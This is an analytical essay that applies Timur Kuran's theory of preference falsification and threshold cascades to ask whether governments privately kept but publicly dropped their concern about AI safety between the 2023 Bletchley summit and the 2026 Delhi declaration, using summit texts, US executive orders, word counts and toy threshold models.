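# Did governments hide their concern about AI safety in 2025? The retreat after the Paris summit as a possible reverse cascade

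## Hidden preferences, and how governments spoke of AI safety before 2025

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration accepting that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. In Paris the US vice president, JD Vance, complained of "hand-wringing about safety", and the American and British governments refused to sign the summit's statement. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the same change of tone through the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies, the NATO alliance and the Munich Security Conference.

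Officials may have changed their minds, or voters may have replaced them. Less obviously, many of the people who had warned about AI may have stayed worried but stopped saying so because speaking out had begun to hurt them. The economist Timur Kuran, of Duke University, has studied since the 1980s how people hide what they want and what happens when they stop hiding it. He built his theory to explain revolutions, in which people suddenly voice an opposition they had long kept to themselves. In AI policy in 2025, the process would have to run in reverse, with people no longer voicing concerns they still held.

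### What it means to hide a preference

A person's private preference is what they would say they want or fear if they faced no social or political penalty for saying it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, equates it with the position they would take in a secret ballot. Their public preference is what they say in front of others. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for voicing a public preference that differs from the private one because of perceived pressure. In the 1989 model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand against the discomfort of betraying their own view. Kuran told Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that all of us would rather be honest.

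Politicians also falsify their preferences, and sometimes they admit it. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, recalls a friend whose appointment to a government job went before the Senate. A senator she knew voted against her, and when she asked why, he replied that more people supported her than had voted for her. Another senator held up Sunstein's own nomination under President Obama for a long time, then met Sunstein and told him that he would be great in the job, but that the senator would of course vote against him. Anyone relying on the Senate's records would have concluded that both senators opposed the nominees on the merits. These are only anecdotes, but they show that politicians can hide their preferences under little pressure, without a secret police to fear.

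Falsification differs from self-censorship, which is keeping quiet. A minister who fears AI censors herself if she leaves the subject out of a speech, and falsifies her view if she tells the audience that the danger is overblown. In practice the two overlap, because an enthusiastic speech that never mentions danger also gives the audience an impression of what the speaker thinks. But an omission is much weaker evidence of a hidden view than a false statement would be, because speakers leave things out for many reasons, including boredom with the subject.

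A person's threshold is the share of others who must already have changed their public position before that person changes theirs. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, a study of the crowds that brought down the Romanian regime and later ones, describes Kuran's threshold as the point where a person finds it easier to join the opposition than to go on pretending. A cascade is a chain in which each person's public change pushes the next person past their threshold. In his conversation with Mounk, Kuran called the mechanism "safety in numbers". The first critic cannot know whether a second will follow, nor can the second know whether there will be a third. Mounk pointed out that a society can be full of discontent and stay quiet because too few people are willing to go first to bring out anyone else.

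Eastern Europe in 1989 shows the whole sequence. In June 1953 half a million East Germans rose against their government, which put the revolt down by force, and for the next thirty-six years mass demonstrations were unheard of. Then, as Lohmann recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, citizens of Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September 1989. More than 300,000 turned out on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. The speed astonished nearly everyone, including the marchers. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, explains the surprise by preference falsification: East Europeans who despised their governments had hidden their views, which misled everybody, themselves included, about the chances of a successful uprising. Once some of them lost their fear, each march made the next one safer to join. This explanation is easier to check because the communist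 authorities ran confidential opinion surveys. The Czechoslovak government's bulletin of poll results carried a reminder that researchers should not show it even to their friends. Such surveys recorded a steep fall in faith in the system after 1985, years before the mass marches.

Nobody has opened a comparable archive on what ministers and their advisers privately think about AI, and recollections are a poor substitute. Kuran's theory predicts that after a revolution, people who had been content will claim that they had secretly opposed the old regime, because the claim is now safe and even useful. An official who says in 2026 that he was worried throughout 2025 may be doing the same.

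The theory also allows for people falling silent. Kuran told Mounk that a movement can win power by freeing people to state a preference they had hidden, and can then make it risky for others to state theirs. In AI policy, a reverse cascade is one in which people stop voicing a concern they still hold.

### What officials meant by "AI safety"

Governments use "AI safety" to mean preventing serious harm from AI, but officials never settled which harms count. When G7 leaders met in Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018, safety was one item on a list that also included accountability, liability, security, bias and misuse. By 2023 the term had come close to covering the whole list. That year the G7 governments drew up a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their models for biological threats, invest in cybersecurity, respect intellectual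 property and evaluate whether a model could replicate itself. Self-replication is one of the concerns grouped under loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human direction and nobody can stop them. Kraus finds that the code also covers misinformation, diversity and climate change. The institute that the British government set up in 2023 to test AI models initially pledged to study bias and misinformation as well.

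Because "AI safety" covered so many risks, one official could sign a safety statement out of fear of engineered pathogens, and another could sign it out of fear of faked election videos or discriminatory hiring software. This breadth helped governments gather signatures, since almost anyone could find a reason to sign, but it also made the phrase easy to attack. According to Kraus, some Republicans came to believe that "AI safety" was often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and he grants that the phrase does sometimes cover politically divisive subjects.

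This makes it harder to infer private concern from public vocabulary. Suppose an official stops using the word "safety". She may always have disliked the material on bias and be relieved to drop it. She may still fear biological weapons but now discuss them under "AI security", the narrower term that British ministers adopted in February 2025, which centres on cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. Or she may fear loss of control and have decided to keep that to herself. She has hidden something only in the last case, but counting the word "safety" in her speeches would not distinguish between the three, so a useful test has to specify the harm.

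### The official record of 2023 and 2024

The cautious period was short, and before it governments wrote about AI with optimism and without alarm. Kraus reviewed the G7's documents and found that artificial intelligence first appeared in a 1982 address by the French president François Mitterrand, then almost never until 2016. From 2016 to 2018, G7 leaders and ministers wrote mostly about growth and social benefit, and put risk in an annex or a subordinate clause. In 2019 they noted possible effects on privacy and democracy. The following year, G7 countries joined others in founding the Global Partnership on AI, whose fifteen original members promised to support responsible and "human-centric" use of the technology.

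The release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the mood within months. A prominent open letter called for a pause in training more powerful systems, and by late May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive had testified before Congress and warned of human extinction. Governments moved quickly by their own standards. Britain announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). Under Japan's presidency, the G7 leaders opened the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on the opportunities and risks of generative AI that produced a set of principles and the code of conduct. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, says in a remark quoted in Kraus's article that the code's drafters built heavily on voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had already made to the White House.

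On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. It also directed federal agencies to work on discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers, so American policy, too, treated safety in the broad sense. The Bletchley summit opened two days later, and the United States launched its own AI Safety Institute that November.

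The effort spread and became more routine during 2024. The United States introduced the first major resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and 193 countries, including China, supported it. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions, and senior officials from both countries met in Geneva to discuss AI. At the Seoul summit in May, governments agreed that their safety institutes should cooperate, and sixteen companies made commitments on severe risks from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Japan, Canada and South Korea said they would found their own institutes. In the autumn, the United States announced an international network of institutes, which also included Australia, France and the European Union.

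Governments' tone had gradually become more mixed before it turned sharply at the Paris summit in February 2025. France had begun to resist European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023. In 2024, G7 ministers gave opportunities and risks roughly equal space, and even their paper on AI and tourism had several pages on what could go wrong. NATO added a section on misuse to its AI strategy and in the same month planned a programme to adopt new technologies faster.

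It is hard to judge how much private conviction lay behind these many documents. Biden's order placed real duties on companies, but most of the other measures were voluntary. The United States signed the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty in autumn 2024 after seeking exemptions for private companies. Both chambers of Congress explored legislation during these two years, yet the country entered 2025 without a comprehensive federal AI law. Endorsing a declaration on catastrophic risk was easy in 2023, and a government that declined would have looked careless. Some officials may therefore have voiced more concern than they felt. Sunstein reports that several people told him in early 2025 that they had never liked diversity programmes and could not say so until then. Officials who had always found talk of AI catastrophe silly may have been in the same position. If so, they falsified their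 preferences in 2023 and spoke candidly afterwards.

### The question

A reverse cascade could have happened only if officials were already concerned about AI safety, whether publicly or privately. The documents of 2023 and 2024 establish that governments voiced this concern, but not which officials believed it or which of the many harms they had in mind.

Voicing concern about AI safety must then have begun to carry a penalty, such as a lost post or budget, a quarrel with Washington, or the label of an enemy of growth. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders anxious to calm relations with the Trump administration may have hesitated to push AI policies it disliked. That is a reasonable guess about incentives, but evidence for it would have to show who faced what penalty and when, and whether they were still speaking freely the month before.

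The claim also requires that the concern survived in private after the public talk stopped. This is by far the hardest part to show. A confidential survey would show it, as would a 2025 memo in which an official describes a danger that the minister's speech left out, or private remarks that a listener wrote down at the time. Without such evidence, we can't tell an official who has hidden a fear from one who has lost it. People do lose fears, particularly when the predicted disaster doesn't happen and the product proves useful.

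No published study seems to measure all three. There is separate evidence on each, but its quality varies, and much of it concerns the general public or people in the AI industry, who face different pressures from ministers and civil servants.

Even a full set of such evidence would not show that there was a cascade, in which each official's silence makes silence easier for the next. A hundred officials in a dozen capitals could each have seen the American election result and decided to hide their concern without being influenced by the others' silence.

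## What governments said from January 2025 to February 2026

### The orders of January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation was one line in Executive Order 14148, item (ggg) of section 2, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of federal law. It ended the requirement in Biden's order that developers of the most powerful models report safety tests to the government. Biden had signed another AI order, on building AI infrastructure, six days before the inauguration, and Trump left that one in force until 23 July.

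Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order made it national policy to keep and extend America's lead in AI, for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and what Trump called "human flourishing". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI.

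Trump's order doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk", and "safe" appears only in the title of the earlier order he had revoked. The only fault in AI systems he mentioned was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He didn't say whether AI is dangerous, so the text is consistent with his advisers either fearing engineered pathogens or thinking that fear absurd.

### Vance's speech in Paris

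President Macron of France and Prime Minister Modi of India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second day. According to the full transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier.

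He then made four points. First, American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the preferred partner of countries that wanted to use it. Second, excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he hoped to hear a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions. Third, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship. Fourth, the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path" that created jobs.

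Much of the rest of Vance's speech was aimed at Europe, as Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported. Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR, whose costs he said had led some firms to block European users. He said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America would not accept it. Later that month, Kraus reports, Trump signed an order that described tariffs and other measures against foreign actions that harm American companies, such as digital services taxes. These threats were directed at governments that regulate or tax American firms. Neither man threatened anyone for talking about the dangers of AI, although a nervous diplomat might have worried that doing so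 would also bring retaliation.

Vance's "hand-wringing about safety" line comes from a passage on energy. He complained that allied countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids when AI needed electricity and chips. He said the future would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories.

He went on to say that the companies demanding regulation most aggressively were very often those that already led the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the incumbent. This argument can apply even if AI is dangerous, because a rule can address a real hazard and still cost a small firm proportionally far more than a large one. But it gives politicians a reason to discount the industry's warnings, including some of the best-known warnings of 2023, which came from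 OpenAI's chief executive.

Vance did name some dangers. He said that authoritarian states had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that his government would block such efforts. He also described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. Such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands, he said, but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He counted AI among the other things that people might think of as dangerous, and said that holding back would put at risk what Lafayette and the American founders had begun. This did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", he said, "but focus matters", and the focus now had to be on opportunity.

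Overall, Vance's speech ranks safety below other goals without dismissing it. He did not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he never mentioned biological weapons or loss of control. His most direct denial was about work, when he said that AI would never replace human beings and that industry leaders who talked about that fear were missing the point. That claim is more likely to contradict a private belief than anything he said about safety, but nothing in the transcript suggests that he disbelieved it.

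### What the Paris signatories agreed

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the summit's joint statement together with a list of signatories. They set themselves six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, "safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- a good future for workers
- sustainability
- international coordination

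They announced a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. They also noted that this was the first summit in the series to discuss energy, and welcomed an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use. A network of other observatories would study AI's effects on jobs.

In a short paragraph on safety near the end, the signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits but merely "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, a word diplomats use to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The only risk they promise to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity", which covers misinformation.

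The Paris text includes none of the specific concerns or company responsibilities that governments set out in 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned of catastrophe and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned loss of control, as "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and said that companies building unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing.

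The Paris statement contained no warning of catastrophe, so the United States was not refusing to give one when it declined to sign. Britain also declined, for its own reasons. The statement did cover gender equality, sustainability and the integrity of information, which are close to the subjects that some Republicans suspected were being promoted covertly under the label "AI safety".

The list has 58 countries, counting the Vatican, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. It includes China, India and 22 of the 28 countries represented at Bletchley. Besides the United States and Britain, the missing Bletchley countries are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, though their absence doesn't necessarily mean they refused to join.

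### The G7 writes about prosperity

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute within days of the summit, and the United States renamed its own in June. Other gatherings dropped the subject more quietly. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies had signed a pledge to limit the technology's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and Kraus notes that the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it. At its 2025 summit, NATO published a summary of its plan for adopting new technologies, which set a limit of 24 months between identifying a need and putting the technology into service. The alliance accepted that "some acquisition and procedural risks" were part of moving fast. These are risks of buying the wrong equipment, or buying it the wrong way, and have little to do with the subject of the 2023 declarations.

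On 17 June, at their summit in Canada, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity (G7, 2025). The word "safety" does not appear in it, and "safe" appears only once, in the title of a 2024 action plan. The leaders used the word "risk" once, for the danger that developing countries will suffer "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", which they presented as a concern they had heard from those countries. They mentioned "negative externalities", an economist's term for harms to people outside a transaction, four times. Two of these mentions concern energy, and the other two are not tied to any particular harm.

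The statement's commitments are nearly all about getting people to use AI. The leaders announced a "Grand Challenge" to find AI tools for government offices and "Rapid Solution Labs" to develop them. They also announced a roadmap to help small businesses adopt AI. Their ministers were to deliver a workplan on AI and energy by the end of the year.

The G7 leaders' statement still mentions the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the 2023 code of conduct, by name in several places. The leaders cited it mainly as a way to build trust, so that small firms could reassure their customers, and they promised to raise awareness of the system through which companies report on how they follow the code. No G7 government renounced the code in this statement, but the leaders left out the dangers it had been written to address.

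### The AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump had ordered in January came out on 23 July 2025. One section is titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and Kraus quotes the plan's statement that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan criticized too many international efforts for promoting burdensome rules, or vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas". It also called for the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to look for problems in their systems. It did not propose scrapping the framework.

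The plan also deals with severe risks, and in more detail than the Paris or G7 statements. The renamed American institute would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. The government would fund research into interpreting and controlling AI systems, partly because developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output. Federally funded researchers would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, as a precaution against someone assembling a pathogen.

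American officials were still mentioning danger in the summer of 2025. They had stopped using the old label and were openly hostile to regulation and to the material on bias, but they wrote specifically about weapons in a document that the White House launched with some publicity at an event called "Winning the AI Race".

### Washington against the states

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, so binding rules came increasingly from the states. By August 2025, according to Kraus, these included 18 new laws in California, a general AI act in Texas and a law on mental health chatbots in Utah. Republicans in Congress tried to block state laws without replacing them with a federal one. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

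The argument over state AI laws showed that some politicians had come to distrust the word "safety". In April Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, accused a non-profit group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he called Biden-era censorship around race and gender. But opinion on state laws did not divide neatly by party. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed one of the most important state AI laws in 2024, then supported a federal moratorium a year later. The Senate vote isn't good evidence of hidden fear about advanced AI, because senators could have voted to protect the states' powers, children, or musicians whose voices AI can imitate, without thinking about loss of control.

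After the administration failed in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December. In its opening lines he recalled Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry", using the verb Vance had used in Paris about restrictions on AI. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them, except for those on child safety.

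Some official work on AI risk continued in public throughout this period. Kraus lists the International AI Safety Report, which Britain backed, research priorities on AI safety agreed in Singapore, the first British dialogue with China on AI, and the UN's preparations for a scientific panel. He judges that such efforts were increasingly the exception. But they show that a government could still endorse a document with "AI safety" in the title in 2025, at least when scientists wrote it.

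### The Delhi declaration

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Delegates expected a declaration on Friday the 20th, but it came out late on Saturday, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. By then 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it, including the United States and China. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) later published with the full text has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The countries include Britain, Russia, Iran and Israel.

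The signatories organised the text around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing resources. They came closest to discussing danger in the section on "Secure and Trusted AI", where they agreed that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. They also recognised the value of security in AI systems, voluntary industry-led measures, and policies that enable innovation. They did not say what AI systems needed securing against, and they did not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

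The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times in fewer than 900 words and applies it to almost everything the summit produced. Fortune judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The lack of obligations may help explain why so many governments accepted the text, including some that agree on very little else.

Of the 28 countries that had accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the Delhi declaration a little over two years later. The Delhi declaration contains no such warning. The 26 governments that endorsed it did not retract the Bletchley statement, though several of them had changed hands since 2023.

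### Counting the words

The table shows how many times "safety", "risk" and "opportunity" occur in four of these documents. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" and leave out the lists of signatories. Lengths are approximate.

| Document | Length in words | "Safety" | "Risk" | "Opportunity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1,135 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
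| Paris statement, February 2025 | 800 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| G7 statement with annex, June 2025 | 1,700 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Seoul in May 2024, leaders were still using the language of the Bletchley summit. Ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which puts "safe" first in its title. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) describes the declaration as confirming a shared understanding of opportunities and risks.

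The word "risk" had almost disappeared from the summit statements by Paris, where the United States did not sign. "Safety" lasted slightly longer. It appears four times in the Paris statement, including once in the name of the Bletchley summit. "Opportunity" was always rare in the summit texts and did not replace either word. Only the G7 leaders made the switch to "opportunity" that Vance had announced in Paris. The governments in Paris and Delhi wrote about access, skills, energy and cooperation, which are the interests of countries that mostly buy AI from others.

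Counting words is a crude way to measure concern, as Vance's speech shows. He said "safety" five times, compared with four in the whole Paris statement, but mostly to play it down. He used "risk" to say that governments were too "risk averse", that small firms were risking fines, and that innovators needed to take risks. A program that scored documents by vocabulary would have rated him as fairly concerned, and would have missed the G7's "negative externalities" and Delhi's "security aspects", which may or may not refer to the earlier safety concerns.

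The two texts also differ partly because their hosts chose different themes. The British government called a meeting about the safety of frontier models and got a declaration on that subject, whereas the Indian government called one about development. Choosing a different theme was still one of the ways official language changed.

A joint text is also a particularly poor guide to what governments believe, because ninety governments can publish only what the most reluctant of them will accept. If eighty had wanted a sentence on biological weapons and ten had objected, the Delhi declaration might well read the same. The Bletchley text was a compromise of the same kind, so we can't infer from either count how many ministers were frightened.

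Officials left things out of all the documents, but they did not claim in any of the joint statements that advanced AI is safe or that the warnings of 2023 were mistaken.

### The main moves in date order

The table includes the decisions on the two institutes and those taken in Europe and Asia.

| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | Britain publishes an AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI |
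| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on American AI dominance |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks in Paris; the United States and Britain do not sign the summit statement |
| 14 February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| February 2025 | The Munich Security Conference meets without replacing the lapsed pledge on AI and elections |
| February 2025 | Trump signs an order describing tariffs against foreign measures that harm American technology companies |
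| First half of 2025 | The European Commission withdraws its AI liability directive, and Sweden's prime minister calls for a pause in rolling out the AI Act |
| May 2025 | The House of Representatives passes a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws |
| June 2025 | The United States renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| 17 June 2025 | G7 leaders issue their statement on AI for prosperity |
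| June 2025 | NATO publishes a summary of its plan for rapid adoption of new technologies |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate removes the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| By August 2025 | Japan passes a law to promote AI research and use, and South Korea enacts one that some commentators find friendlier to innovation than the EU's |
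| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws |
| 21 February 2026 | India releases the Delhi declaration, with the United States, Britain and China among those endorsing it |

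## How a cascade into silence would work

### What an official weighs before speaking

Suppose an official believes that advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and is deciding whether to say so in a speech. Saying so might change policy. It might also help or hurt her standing with her minister, her colleagues and allied governments. Whatever the outcome, she would rather say what she thinks than hide it.

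Kuran left the effect on policy out of his 1989 model. He was writing about the citizens of a whole country, where no ordinary person's choice decides whether the regime survives. Each citizen therefore takes the outcome as given, and sides with the government or the opposition for the sake of reputation and integrity alone. Kuran writes the person's utility, the economist's term for how well a choice suits someone, as a sum:

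V = R + N

R is the utility a person gets from being known to hold a view. N is the utility of integrity, which is highest when a person's public preference matches their private one and falls as the two move apart. R depends on what other people do. Kuran assumes that a side rewards its supporters more as it grows, because members give each other company, support and a sense of importance.

The economist Gordon Tullock also left the outcome out of his 1974 theory of revolution, but unlike Kuran he left out integrity as well. Tullock's citizen changes sides as soon as the other side offers better rewards, even if he finds its programme abominable. Kuran thought this only partly fitted Iran in 1978 and 1979. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Ayatollah Khomeini as the Shah weakened, but not all at once, and some held out even after he had fallen, at great danger to themselves. In Kuran's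 model, the people who most prefer the old ruler hold out longest, because pretending to support the new one would compromise their integrity the most.

A person's threshold follows from the sum of R and N. As the opposition grows, the rewards for joining it rise and the rewards for staying with the government fall. A secret opponent switches when the government's rewards no longer make up for the strain of pretending to support it. Granovetter (1978) had already described riots this way in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. Joining a riot becomes less risky as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. People differ in how much safety they need before joining.

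### Turning the model round

In a reverse cascade, the official starts out speaking. Her threshold is now the share of her peers who must be silent before she falls silent too.

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Let q be the share of her peers who are silent, and suppose that their silence makes it worth 10q points of reputation for her to be silent as well. That is nothing when everyone is talking and 5 points when half have stopped. Let b stand for any reward for silence that doesn't depend on her peers, such as pleasing a minister who dislikes the subject. Let c be what it costs her in self-respect to hide her worry. She falls silent when

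b + 10q ≥ c

which makes her threshold (c − b)/10. If b is zero, an official for whom hiding costs 2 points falls silent once 20 per cent of her peers have done so, and one for whom it costs 6 points holds out until 60 per cent. If a new minister adds 1 point to b for the whole office, everybody's threshold drops by 10 percentage points.

So an official's threshold can fall because the penalty for speaking has grown or because the official has become less worried. In the example that follows, only the penalties change.

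### Ten worried officials

*COU 4*, a University of Rochester course exercise on Kuran's model of uprisings, uses a population of ten, and ten officials are enough here too. Each official counts every silent colleague as 10 per cent and leaves herself out of the count.

| Silence thresholds, in per cent | Share silent, round by round | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10 | 10 |
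| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 90 |
| 0, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90, 100 | 100 |

In the first row, the official with a threshold of zero stops talking about AI risk whatever the others do, so 10 per cent of the officials are now silent. The next two officials will stop only once 20 per cent have, so they keep talking, and so does everyone else.

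In the second row, one of those two has a threshold of 10 instead of 20, perhaps because her minister passed her over for a post after her last speech. She stops speaking after the first official does, which brings the silent share to 20 per cent. That is enough to silence the next official, and so on until nine have stopped and only the official with a threshold of 100 is still speaking. The average threshold has fallen from 47 to 46. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) describes this sensitivity as a general feature of such models, in which very small differences in how thresholds are spread can decide whether everyone moves or almost nobody does.

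In the third row, every official's threshold is 10 points lower than in the first, except for the one already at zero. In the model, this would represent a common cause, such as a change of government in Washington that makes talking about safety a little riskier for everyone. The change makes nine officials slightly more ready to follow each other into silence, and all nine do, though it would not have silenced any of them by itself.

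With a larger penalty, fewer officials would stop because of the cascade. If every threshold fell by 50 points, six of the ten officials would stop at once, whatever their colleagues did, and only the last four would stop because others had. If every threshold fell by 100 points, all ten would stop on their own. A retreat can therefore combine a common cause and a cascade in any proportion.

A false rumour could also start the process. If the ten officials in the first row believe that two of them have dropped the subject when only one has, the two officials with thresholds of 20 fall silent. The rumour becomes true, and the silence spreads to nine people. The same thing can happen in Kuran's model, because people in it act on the share of support they expect, not the share that exists.

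In the model, some people can also count for more than others. Kuran notes that a lieutenant in the capital has more influence than a peasant in an isolated region. If the first official in the first row counted for 20 per cent instead of 10, and the others shared the rest equally, her silence alone would set off the other eight who can be moved. Similarly, a retreat by the United States might spread among governments whose thresholds would have stopped a retreat by Canada from spreading.

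Whether people count themselves matters in groups this small, though it would make no noticeable difference among ten thousand demonstrators. *COU 4* has each person count herself in the total. Under that rule, an official with a threshold of 20 who sees one silent colleague is exactly undecided, because her own silence would bring the total to 20 per cent. If officials facing such a tie keep speaking, the first row still ends at 10 per cent. If they fall silent, the row ends at 100 per cent, because the last official also faces a tie once the other nine have stopped.

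Once silence has spread, removing its cause may do little. If the official in the second row makes peace with her minister and her threshold returns to 20, she still stays silent, because eight colleagues are silent too. In the third row, if the penalty returns to its original level, only the official with the original threshold of 100 starts speaking again. If the penalty then falls far enough to raise every threshold by another 10 points, the whole group starts speaking again, beginning with the most worried. In Kuran's diagrams, too, one set of private views and incentives can support two stable levels of public opposition, and a society's starting point determines which one it reaches.

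### Why the public record cannot settle it

Now take an official who never believed that AI could cause a catastrophe but said in 2023 that it could, because his colleagues expected it. He would gain 8 points of relief from no longer pretending, so his c is −8. He would still lose 10 points of reputation if he fell silent before anyone else, so his b is −10. His threshold is (−8 + 10)/10, or 20 per cent. A worried official whose c is 2 and whose b is zero has the same threshold.

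Ten officials who had only pretended to be worried could have the same thresholds as ten who really were, and fall silent in the same order. The two groups' speeches would look the same, even though the worried officials would be starting to hide their views and the pretenders would be ceasing to hide theirs. The model is usually applied to cases like the pretenders', in which people give up a public position they never believed in.

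The size of the penalties for speaking could distinguish the two groups. The worried official goes silent only when silence is rewarded more than speaking, by at least 2 points. The pretender goes silent while speaking is still rewarded more, because he values honesty more than the approval he gives up. So if officials dropped the subject while talking about it still did them no harm, they were probably not hiding a fear. If they dropped it only after someone had lost a post or a budget, either account is possible.

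In *Private and Public Preferences*, Kuran (1990) observes that a man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but not necessarily that he wants a change of government. Similarly, an official who chooses to leave catastrophe out of a speech may still worry about it.

Duffy and Lafky (2018) point out in *Living a Lie* that in the field it may be impossible to know anyone's true preference at a given moment, so they brought players into a laboratory and assigned preferences to them. In one version, twelve players chose publicly between X and Y in each period. Each player earned 9 times the share of players making the same choice if that choice matched their assigned preference, and 3 times the share if it didn't. Everyone preferred X at first, and in each period one more player's preference changed to Y.

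By Duffy and Lafky's formula, the players who prefer Y should hide it until there are four of them. After that, everyone should choose honestly until ten players prefer Y, when the two who still prefer X should start pretending to prefer Y. If a false choice paid 6 times the share instead of 3, the supporters of Y should hide until there were six of them, and the supporters of X should start pretending once eight players preferred Y, so the change would begin later and finish faster.

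The players broadly behaved as the theory predicted. Stronger rewards for conformity delayed the change and made it more abrupt. But Duffy and Lafky rarely saw a whole group stuck in a position that most of its members had privately abandoned, and only when the rewards for conformity were large enough. The players made neutral choices for modest stakes, with no careers at risk, so the result is weak evidence of how often ministers lie. Still, it is a reason to want strong evidence of penalties before concluding that most officials in a government were secretly worried about AI. It would be less surprising to find a few who were still worried among colleagues who had sincerely moved on.

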